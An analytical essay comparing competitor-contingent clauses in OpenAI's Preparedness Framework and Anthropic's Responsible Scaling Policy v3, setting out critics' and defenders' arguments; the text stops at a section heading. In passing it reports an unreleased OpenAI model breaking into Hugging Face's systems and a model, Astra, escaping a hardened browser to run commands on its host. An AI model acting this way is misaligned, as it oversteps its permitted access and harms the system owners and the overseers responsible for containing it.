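# Do escape clauses tied to competitors' behavior undermine voluntary AI safety commitments?

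## What developers promised and what the competitor clauses say

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish documents that set out how they will test new models for severe dangers and what protections they will apply to models that have them. Each company names its document differently, but the general term is safety framework. The protections are called safeguards, and they include filters against misuse, security for the files that make up a trained model, and monitoring of what the model and its users do. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

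A developer that keeps its safety promises may release products later than it could have, or pay for precautions that a less careful rival skips. Racing pressure is the loss a developer expects if it slows down and its rivals do not. Some developers have responded by adding competitor clauses to their safety frameworks. A competitor clause is any wording that makes the developer's duties depend on what other developers do. A unilateral commitment, by contrast, applies regardless of what others do. Critics think a competitor clause deprives the developer's promise of most of its force. Defenders think a promise that states its conditions honestly is more credible, meaning that others have better reason to expect the developer to keep it when doing so is against the developer's interests.

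Who is right depends partly on how a competitor clause is worded, and the wording varies a good deal. OpenAI's April 2025 clause and the clauses Anthropic has used since February 2026 have opposite starting points.

### If this capability, then these safeguards

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise about the developer's own models. The developer names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would be worrying, and promises to have certain safeguards ready before going further with any model that reaches that level. This level is called a capability threshold.

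In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI systems speeding up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient at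 that level.

OpenAI staff test the model, mostly with automated evaluations, and report the results internally. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write another internal report describing the planned safeguards and the evidence that they work. The group then recommends for or against going ahead. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

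OpenAI went through this sequence fairly publicly in 2026 with a model named Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed ones, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Expert testers also watched it break out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying machine. In response to Astra reaching the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

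Thresholds are less precise in practice than on paper. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI likewise reserves "holistic judgment" over whether a model has crossed a threshold. So even a promise with no competitor clause leaves the developer room to decide when it applies.

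The frameworks are also voluntary, and Anthropic describes its own that way in the opening sentence. Each developer writes its framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside Anthropic has to agree to it.

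### OpenAI's loosening clause

A loosening clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival acts without comparable ones. OpenAI's is in a short section of its 2025 framework titled "Marginal risk", which means the risk that a developer's system adds to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk that the system poses, whatever other systems exist. OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly guarded model could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would reduce it less than before.

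The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". In the accompanying blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it applies only if the rival releases the system. Anyone can examine a released product to some extent, but outsiders can see little of a model still in development, so the framework's version covers more cases and is harder to check. OpenAI does not define "comparable" in either document.

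Once the trigger has occurred, OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it meets four conditions.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. A rumour would presumably not be enough, but the clause sets no standard of proof and gives no one outside OpenAI a role in confirming it.

OpenAI must then assess that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". On a strict reading, OpenAI could loosen only safeguards that had become nearly useless after the rival's release, because removing any that still prevented much harm would raise the overall risk. On a generous reading, an increase is not meaningful if it looks small compared with the risk the rival has already added, so the clause would permit a good deal. How much the clause permits depends mostly on the meaning of "meaningfully", and OpenAI has not published a number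 or worked example that would show which reading it intends.

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. The framework does not specify when, but in the blog post OpenAI lists the acknowledgement among the things it "would first" do, which suggests that the public would hear before the change.

Finally, OpenAI's own safeguards must remain "more protective" than the rival's, and OpenAI must share evidence that they are. OpenAI says the purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition limits how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards, but that limit depends on how protective the rival's are. If the rival's model has no filter against requests for help with biological weapons, nearly any working filter at OpenAI would meet the condition. Any stricter limit would then have to come from the condition about overall risk.

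The clause is also limited to adjustments "in that capability area", so a rival's carelessness about biology would not justify weaker safeguards in cybersecurity. It permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but does not require it to. However, if the rival later adopted good safeguards, the clause would not oblige OpenAI to restore its own.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions through a less conspicuous part of the framework. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of its listed factors is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' released models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence about their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this step. OpenAI does promise in general to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, so the factor's role might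 become public that way. Still, this ordinary review is probably at least as worth watching for competitors' influence as the clause that drew the attention.

Fortune (2025) reported that under the clause OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier rule against releasing anything above "medium risk". The contrast is fair but incomplete, because the clause as written concerns the level of safeguards, and a rival's release would not by itself free OpenAI to follow. In the same update, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the framework, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It replaced the old ceiling with a duty to minimise risk sufficiently at High and Critical, and the clause is an exception to that duty. At Critical, the duty includes halting development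 until adequate standards exist, so the exception might apply to that requirement too, though OpenAI does not address this.

### Whether the clause survives the 2026 rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that Astra might be at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is mostly about protecting against dangers that arise while a model is in training, by isolating it from the internet, monitoring its reasoning and getting stronger evidence that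 it behaves as intended. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring these protections together, but did not mention the competitor clause.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the old framework. The two alternative tests for Critical cybersecurity capability that it applied to Astra in September match the 2025 text nearly word for word, although OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the loosening clause seems to be still in force. Nothing OpenAI has published about the rewrite indicates whether it plans to keep the clause.

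OpenAI also has a framework without a competitor clause. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. The new framework does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The new framework also has a lower threshold for harm, covering a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

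### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions. The first dates from September 2023, and versions 2.0 to 2.2 date from October 2024 to May 2025. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions came after it, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4 as current on a web page last updated on 2 December 2026.

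The rewrite changed what Anthropic promises to do unilaterally. Anthropic's changelog describes version 2.0 of the policy as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The introduction to version 3 describes the previous policy as a promise to make the absolute risk from Anthropic's models acceptable "without regard to" what other frontier developers did. That phrase comes from Anthropic's later summary, written to explain the change, and not from the older policy, but it shows what Anthropic thinks it has given up. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that a careful developer who pauses alone might leave the world less safe.

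Anthropic replaced the old promise with a three-column table. The first column lists capability thresholds. The second lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what anyone else does. The third lists its recommendations for the whole industry, which are what every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations.

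How much the separation matters varies from row to row:

- For models that could help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections, and expects to meet its own industry recommendation continuously, though without a guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.
- For models that could sabotage the work of the organisations relying on them, it again expects to meet the recommendation.
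- For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design novel weapons, the recommendation is a strong argument that even well-funded teams could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably take security around the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's plan is to extend its current protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. It does not state that it expects to meet the recommendation.
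- For models that could automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, a developer should be able to show that neither users with the backing of a leading state nor its own chief executive could turn the model to catastrophic ends. Anthropic's plan has several demanding parts, including logs of all critical AI development work and ambitious security research. It expects broadly to lead the industry, and makes no guarantee about how safe the result will be.

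Anthropic's plans are close to the recommendations for the earliest abilities and furthest from them for the most advanced ones, where racing pressure is also likely to be strongest. Some of the plans are obligations, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Others come from a roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" but public targets against which it will grade itself.

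### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix to the policy does tie Anthropic's conduct to the industry recommendations in certain competitive situations. It sets out three matching clauses, which are commitments that bind a developer only while rivals meet a stated standard or only while the developer has a clear lead.

The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it ends if a competitor catches up, even if Anthropic has not finished the work that the delay was for.

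"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers the case where competitors are level with Anthropic or close to it. It applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with a highly capable frontier model, or with one on the way, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell what that is, and delay until it does. If even one such competitor lacks a convincing argument, this duty does not apply.

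"General upleveling" is the easiest of the three duties to trigger and the least demanding. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that even one competitor has adopted a protection significantly better than Anthropic's, and if Anthropic could adopt something similar at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but it says it "will not necessarily delay" anything in this case.

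Only the first two scenarios can force a delay, and both depend on the phrase "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which can happen in two ways. The model could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or AI progress could accelerate to twice the rate that Anthropic would expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, with automation as a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models had been growing ninefold a year in effective scale (a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms), the threshold would be growth of about 81-fold in a year.

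Version 3.4 narrowed this definition. Anthropic now states that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research far faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace level. The revision does not appear to concern competitors, and there is an argument for it, since the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. But the duties to delay apply only above the threshold, so they begin later under the narrower definition.

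The scenarios leave out a case that may be more important than those they include. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are close together, all with highly capable models, and only one of the competitors has a convincing safety argument. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor has strong measures. In a close race, this seems at least as likely as the situations the appendix covers. Anthropic answers that the appendix sets a minimum. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and version 3.1 made explicit that it remains free to do so, but the policy does not require it to pause in those cases.

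Anthropic may also argue in its regular risk reports that going ahead is justified partly because its models add little to the danger other developers already create. If it does this when the absolute risk from such systems across the industry is high, it must publish how its capabilities and protections compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It also needs explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's clause in that Anthropic has to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small, but looser in that they don't require it to stay more protective than the rival.

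### Loosening and matching compared

The two designs work differently when a rival releases a very dangerous model with almost no safeguards. OpenAI must still have safeguards in place unless it confirms the release, meets the other conditions and makes an announcement. If Anthropic has no clear lead, the release means that its duty to match careful competitors does not apply, and the appendix does not require it to disclose this.

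Developers often know little about each other's unreleased models and internal protections, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies. A developer that cannot establish the facts must keep its safeguards in place under a loosening clause, but under a matching clause it has no duty yet and must rely on its own judgment. On wording alone, then, OpenAI's clause preserves more of the original promise. Anthropic's clause has the advantage of requiring the company to slow down in circumstances it describes in advance, and the company's duties increase when its competitors have a good safety record.

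| Clause | Type | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: marginal-risk clause | Loosening | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI confirms it | OpenAI may lower safeguards in that area if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival |
| OpenAI: baseline risk in safeguard reviews | Loosening in effect | Other companies' released models have crossed the same threshold | The Safety Advisory Group weighs this with other factors |
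| Anthropic: in the lead | Matching | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic must delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Matching | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue that risk is contained | Anthropic must match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
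| Anthropic: general upleveling | Matching | Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better protection at comparable or lower cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, with no duty to delay |
| Anthropic: marginal-risk reasoning in risk reports | Loosening in effect | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its small share of it | Anthropic may go ahead, but must publish the comparison and its reasons |

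## The case that these clauses empty the commitments

A developer's promise to keep up safeguards matters when keeping it means losing customers or falling behind, which is most likely after a rival has skipped the same precautions. Critics object that a competitor clause releases the developer from its promise at that point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this argument to an Anthropic employee in 2026, saying that people want commitments they can rely on in bad conditions, not only while they are easy to keep.

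Critics made this complaint before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. In April 2025, Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks from technology, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also predicted a race to the bottom and wrote that competitive pressure, not safety, drives the companies' decisions. Neither discussed the conditions OpenAI had attached, so their comments mainly concern the companies' motives.

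The most detailed case comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), he concluded that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed, but he called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it. He still thought people should hold a company to account for breaking its promises.

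### One careless rival is enough

A single careless rival can trigger OpenAI's clause, however many others are careful, because the clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer" in the singular. Apart from the word "frontier", it sets no minimum for how many people use the rival's system or how strong a competitor the rival is.

Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors has a similar weakness. The duty applies only while "all competitors" at or near the highly capable level have convincing safety arguments, so one exception ends it, and exceptions become more likely as the field grows. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of being able to make such an argument, the condition would hold 80% of the time with one rival, 51% with three, and 33% with five. The chances are not independent, because developers copy each other and face some of the same laws, so the probability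 would probably fall more slowly than this. But Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each rival, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Mowshowitz describes the resulting standard as "as responsible as the least responsible major rival", which is slightly inaccurate. When the duty applies, Anthropic has to match the overall protection of a group of careful companies, which is a high standard. The least responsible rival determines whether the duty applies at all. This may be worse from the critics' point of view, since a company that had to match its worst competitor would at least have a minimum to meet. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to choose to do much better than its worst rival, though nothing commits it to do so.

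How much remains of Anthropic's duties to delay depends on whether it has a clear lead and whether all its rivals are careful. The table assumes that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, because otherwise neither duty exists.

| | All rivals are careful | At least one rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It must delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead ("Anthropic in the lead") | The same duty applies, because it does not depend on how careful rivals are |
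| Anthropic has no clear lead | It must delay until it matches its rivals' protections ("Competitors have strong safety measures") | It has no duty to delay |

When Anthropic has a clear lead, its duty to delay lasts only as long as the lead does. If the nearest rival is six months behind and keeps working, Anthropic must delay for at most six months. In a close race among careful companies, the duty has no such time limit. However, if a careless newcomer approached the same level during the delay, the condition that the companies in the race are all careful would no longer hold, and the duty would presumably end.

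The remaining case is a close race with at least one careless rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in the follow-up *Dive Into The Details*, noted that Anthropic's chart omits this case and called it "the most likely scenario". He presumed that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it felt its own protections were sufficiently better than the rival's. He is probably right about the likelihood, because each of the other three cases requires clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Without that evidence, Anthropic's situation falls into this case by default. The "general upleveling" duty could still apply, but it does not require a delay.

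In such a race, Anthropic could cross the threshold a few weeks before anyone else and still have no obligation to delay. OpenAI's clause is stricter here, because it applies only if another developer has already built or released a dangerous system. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast with Anthropic's earlier policy, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

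Anthropic replies that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in that case. The appendix Anthropic published in February 2026 did not contain that sentence. Anthropic added it in April and called the change a clarification.

Critics can fairly answer that a company doesn't need a policy's permission to pause, and that it can strongly consider pausing and then carry on. The sentence still has some value, because Anthropic must explain in each of its regular risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and if so why. Staff and outsiders can therefore ask whether it considered pausing and what it concluded. This gives them a right to an explanation, which constrains Anthropic much less than a duty to delay would.

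### How far safeguards could fall

OpenAI promises to stay "more protective" than the rival whose lapse it is responding to. An imaginary scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safeguards that prevent more harm, shows why critics find this promise weak. One firm is at 80, another is at 75, and a third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 30. If the first two firms both have OpenAI's clause, each could now drop to 31 and still truthfully say it was safer than the third. If a fourth firm then released a model at 10, the minimum would fall to 11.

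The clause does not start such a slide by itself. The firm at 75 cannot cite the firm at 80 as a reason to drop, and the firm at 80 can cite the firm at 75 only to drop as far as 76. Some firm has to drop a long way for its own reasons before others can follow.

This protection weakens if each firm overrates its own safeguards relative to its rival's. Suppose two firms are both at 80 and each underrates the other by 10 points. The first sees its rival at 70 and drops to 71. The second now sees its rival at 61 and drops to 62. The first then drops to 53 and the second to 44, though neither has lied. Mowshowitz, who saw the logic of OpenAI's clause when it appeared in 2025, worried about two labs each calling the other reckless. He suggested allowing an adjustment only if a trusted third party found that the firm's model was no more capable than the rival's and that the firm had all of the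 rival's protections and more.

OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk could stop the fall well before 31. If the third firm's model is free, widely available and as capable as any other, people who want to misuse a model can use that one. The careful firms' extra safeguards protect few people in that case, so the condition might allow a large drop. But if the third firm's model is less capable, or its owner withdraws it after a week, the extra safeguards still prevent a good deal of harm, and the condition forbids removing them. On a strict reading, a firm could therefore seldom get near 31, and the example overstates what OpenAI allows itself to do.

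But a strict reading needs a fixed point of comparison, and OpenAI has not named one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system using set criteria and a stable baseline. Many AI organisations instead measure added risk against baselines they choose themselves, which differ between organisations.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one when each is measured against a moving baseline. Suppose developers treat any increase of up to 5% in overall risk as not meaningful, and measure each adjustment against the risk level at the time. After ten adjustments across the industry that each raise risk by 5%, overall risk is 63% higher, although each developer met its own condition. If they all measured from the original level, the second adjustment would exceed the limit.

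It also matters whether "meaningfully" refers to a proportion or an amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should express added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A proportional limit would let a careful firm add more harm as its rivals became more dangerous. If a reckless rival raised the expected harm in the world from 100 units to 1,000, a tolerance of 5% would grow from 5 units to 50.

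The same paper warns against counting systems that competitors are only expected to build. If companies count these systems, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI largely avoids this problem by requiring confirmation that a rival has already acted. Anthropic's matching clauses are more exposed to it because they depend partly on a forecast of whether a competitor "will soon develop" a highly capable model.

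Critics worry about the wording of the promises as well as the safeguards themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and gave the newer one a lower score for defining how much risk is tolerable, because it allowed comparisons with competitors' risk to justify deployment decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund expect further pressure in this direction. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will treat Anthropic's rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reporting duties that came with it.

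Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a related concern that the rewrite could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He was talking about Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds, not about its competitor clauses, but a standard that moves with competitors' behaviour has the same problem. He did like the new policy's emphasis on open reporting of risks.

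### The company decides when its own exception applies

A developer that invokes a competitor clause saves money or time, and it also decides whether the facts justify invoking it. Williams and Freund write that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on its former loosening clause to get out of pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They use this to argue for the 2026 rewrite, which they came to view fairly positively, but the incentive problem applies equally to the clause OpenAI still has.

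Even with matching clauses, Anthropic and OpenAI still have an incentive to rate their rivals' safety poorly, and Anthropic also has an incentive to rate their speed highly. Anthropic escapes the duty to match its competitors if it finds that one of them lacks a convincing safety argument, and it escapes the duty that comes with a lead if it finds that a competitor is close behind. OpenAI gains if it finds that a competitor's safeguards are poor.

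*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines who has the power to make such findings at OpenAI. It sorts passages of the framework by how strongly each one directs the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. A passage can demand or refuse an action, which leaves no way around it, or merely request, encourage, discourage or allow one. The paper finds that the chief executive or a person he designates appoints the advisory group, sets its budget and staffing, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board may reverse these decisions. The paper concludes that the framework lets the chief executive deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so".

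The study by Coggins and colleagues is better evidence that OpenAI's leadership is hard to bind than that the competitor clause makes it harder to bind. They count almost nothing in the framework as a demand, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". A voluntary promise with no competitor clause would fail that test too.

The clause adds to the general problem of self-policing by letting a company lower its safeguards and still say accurately that it is following its policy. Without the clause, the company would have to break its rule or rewrite it, and everyone could see which it had done. OpenAI would have to announce the change, which limits the advantage, but the public would probably react less strongly to a permitted adjustment than to a broken promise.

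Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, deeply distrusts OpenAI but still thinks the clause is good. He does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. But he thinks a promise to say publicly that it is adjusting, and to share evidence, is better than none, and the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. He also thinks the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI much with or without the clause. If he is right, removing the clause would achieve little.

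At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". A decision requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal-risk reasoning played a large enough role in it, but Anthropic does not specify who determines whether it did.

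Mowshowitz objects most to the standard of a "strong argument" that risk is contained. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he writes, and "they decide what is a good argument". In his view, a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is good. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic to make this judgment may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to make it, and Anthropic recommends the same standard for all of them. He acknowledges that a government with the power to decide could use it as leverage over companies for other purposes.

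Anthropic's judgments are subject to some checks. It must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and it promises not to impose agreements that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review. Without a request, the policy requires one only if a report both covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. A third party also reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

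### What rivals and staff learn from the clause

Critics also think a competitor clause does harm even before a rival lapses, because everyone knows in advance that the promise won't hold if one does.

The only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is that people get angry and trust the company less. Mowshowitz regards this anger as the enforcement mechanism, and thinks a company removes it by announcing exceptions beforehand. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a pause under Anthropic's old promise would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. A company that reports an unacceptably high risk but justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have that effect. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss than other critics because they had always thought a pause unlikely.

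A competitor that reads the clause learns that Anthropic may not match its restraint unless every other developer also holds back. Mowshowitz predicts that this will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices and embolden those that want to press ahead regardless. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues, more harshly, that a company that has decided the race is better with it taking part can never decide to stop. If so, the condition that would end Anthropic's exemption may never be met, because each company can cite the others as its reason to continue. The fear is plausible, but nobody in this dispute offers evidence that a competitor has changed its plans after reading one of these clauses.

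If a team knows that the company cannot release a model until certain security is in place, it has a strong reason to pay for that security early, and managers who want the release have a reason to help. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the successes of its earlier policy. It hopes to get the same effect by publishing a roadmap and grading its own progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the risk of looking bad is as strong an incentive as being unable to release, and fears that Anthropic will underinvest in precautions. He also worries that the company will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, and so will be unprepared if its leaders later want to.

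People had also relied on the old promise. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Ó hÉigeartaigh believes that Anthropic used the apparent firmness of its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that much of the early policy's text, and many employees' statements about it in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have. He called this poor judgment that deserves criticism, but disputed that it had made regulation less likely.

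The earlier policy always had a loosening clause in a footnote, which Williams and Freund point out made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. People disagreed about whether anyone should have known this. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite, one participant replied to a critic that their past writing on "if-then" commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. The discussion then turned to a passage saying that developers would delay a model "if needed", and to how odd it would be to read it as containing an unstated exception for what other groups do.

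This history weakens the critics' argument a little. Staff and outsiders evidently treated the promise as firm despite its inconspicuous escape clause, so a commitment with such a clause can still influence people. But that influence depended on people overlooking the clause or not taking it seriously. Anthropic has now made its conditions prominent, so nobody can rely on the new policy in the same way.

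### What the critics expect to happen

If the critics are right, developers will use the flexibility that the clauses give them. After a rival releases a dangerous system without good safeguards, OpenAI will probably either announce an adjustment eventually or lower its safeguards without announcing it. It could do the latter through its ordinary safeguard review, where the risk from rivals' models is already a factor, so a lack of announcements would be only weak evidence against the critics. Anthropic's matching clauses are even harder to test, because a duty that never takes effect gives outsiders nothing to observe. The best evidence for the critics would probably be Anthropic abandoning one of its published plans and citing competitors as the reason.

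Critics also expect no developer to make a serious sacrifice for safety unless its rivals do too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, says that as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive later backed out when the time came. He makes one exception for Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's estimate was about zero.

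Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly". This is an unusually clear test for this debate, although he does not specify how long or how costly the pause must be. He also does not require Anthropic to pause alone, and a pause that rivals had agreed to match would be consistent with the critics' view. To test that view of competitor clauses, one company would have to make a long, costly pause while its competitors carried on.

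If competitive pressure drives the policies, companies should also tend to revise them shortly before releasing a model that the old text would have delayed. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing its retreat openly instead of quietly changing the policy right before a release. Dates alone cannot settle the question, because he estimates that a new model comes out about every two months, so any revision falls within about a month of some release. A revision would support the critics only if it removed a requirement that the next model was about to fail.

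## The case that an honest condition is more credible than a promise a firm could not keep

Anthropic's defenders agree with the critics that in February 2026 the company dropped requirements it did not expect to meet, but they think it was right to do so before the requirements applied. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, explains why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed hackers once the models reached the next capability thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

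Karnofsky worked with METR on the basic idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He wrote the post on his own behalf. His involvement makes him well informed but not neutral, and he is also married to one of Anthropic's founders.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its public case for action by others was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Its example was RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organisations and which RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic also said the later safeguards were still mostly blank and it could have written them to make compliance easy,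 but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That option would probably have drawn much less criticism, so rejecting it counts somewhat in the company's favour.

An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's reason for its own clause is narrower. It concerns how much good a safeguard still does after a rival's release, not which promises a firm can keep under pressure. Most of the arguments below therefore come from Anthropic's defenders, though some would also apply to OpenAI.

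### Promises that outsiders should discount

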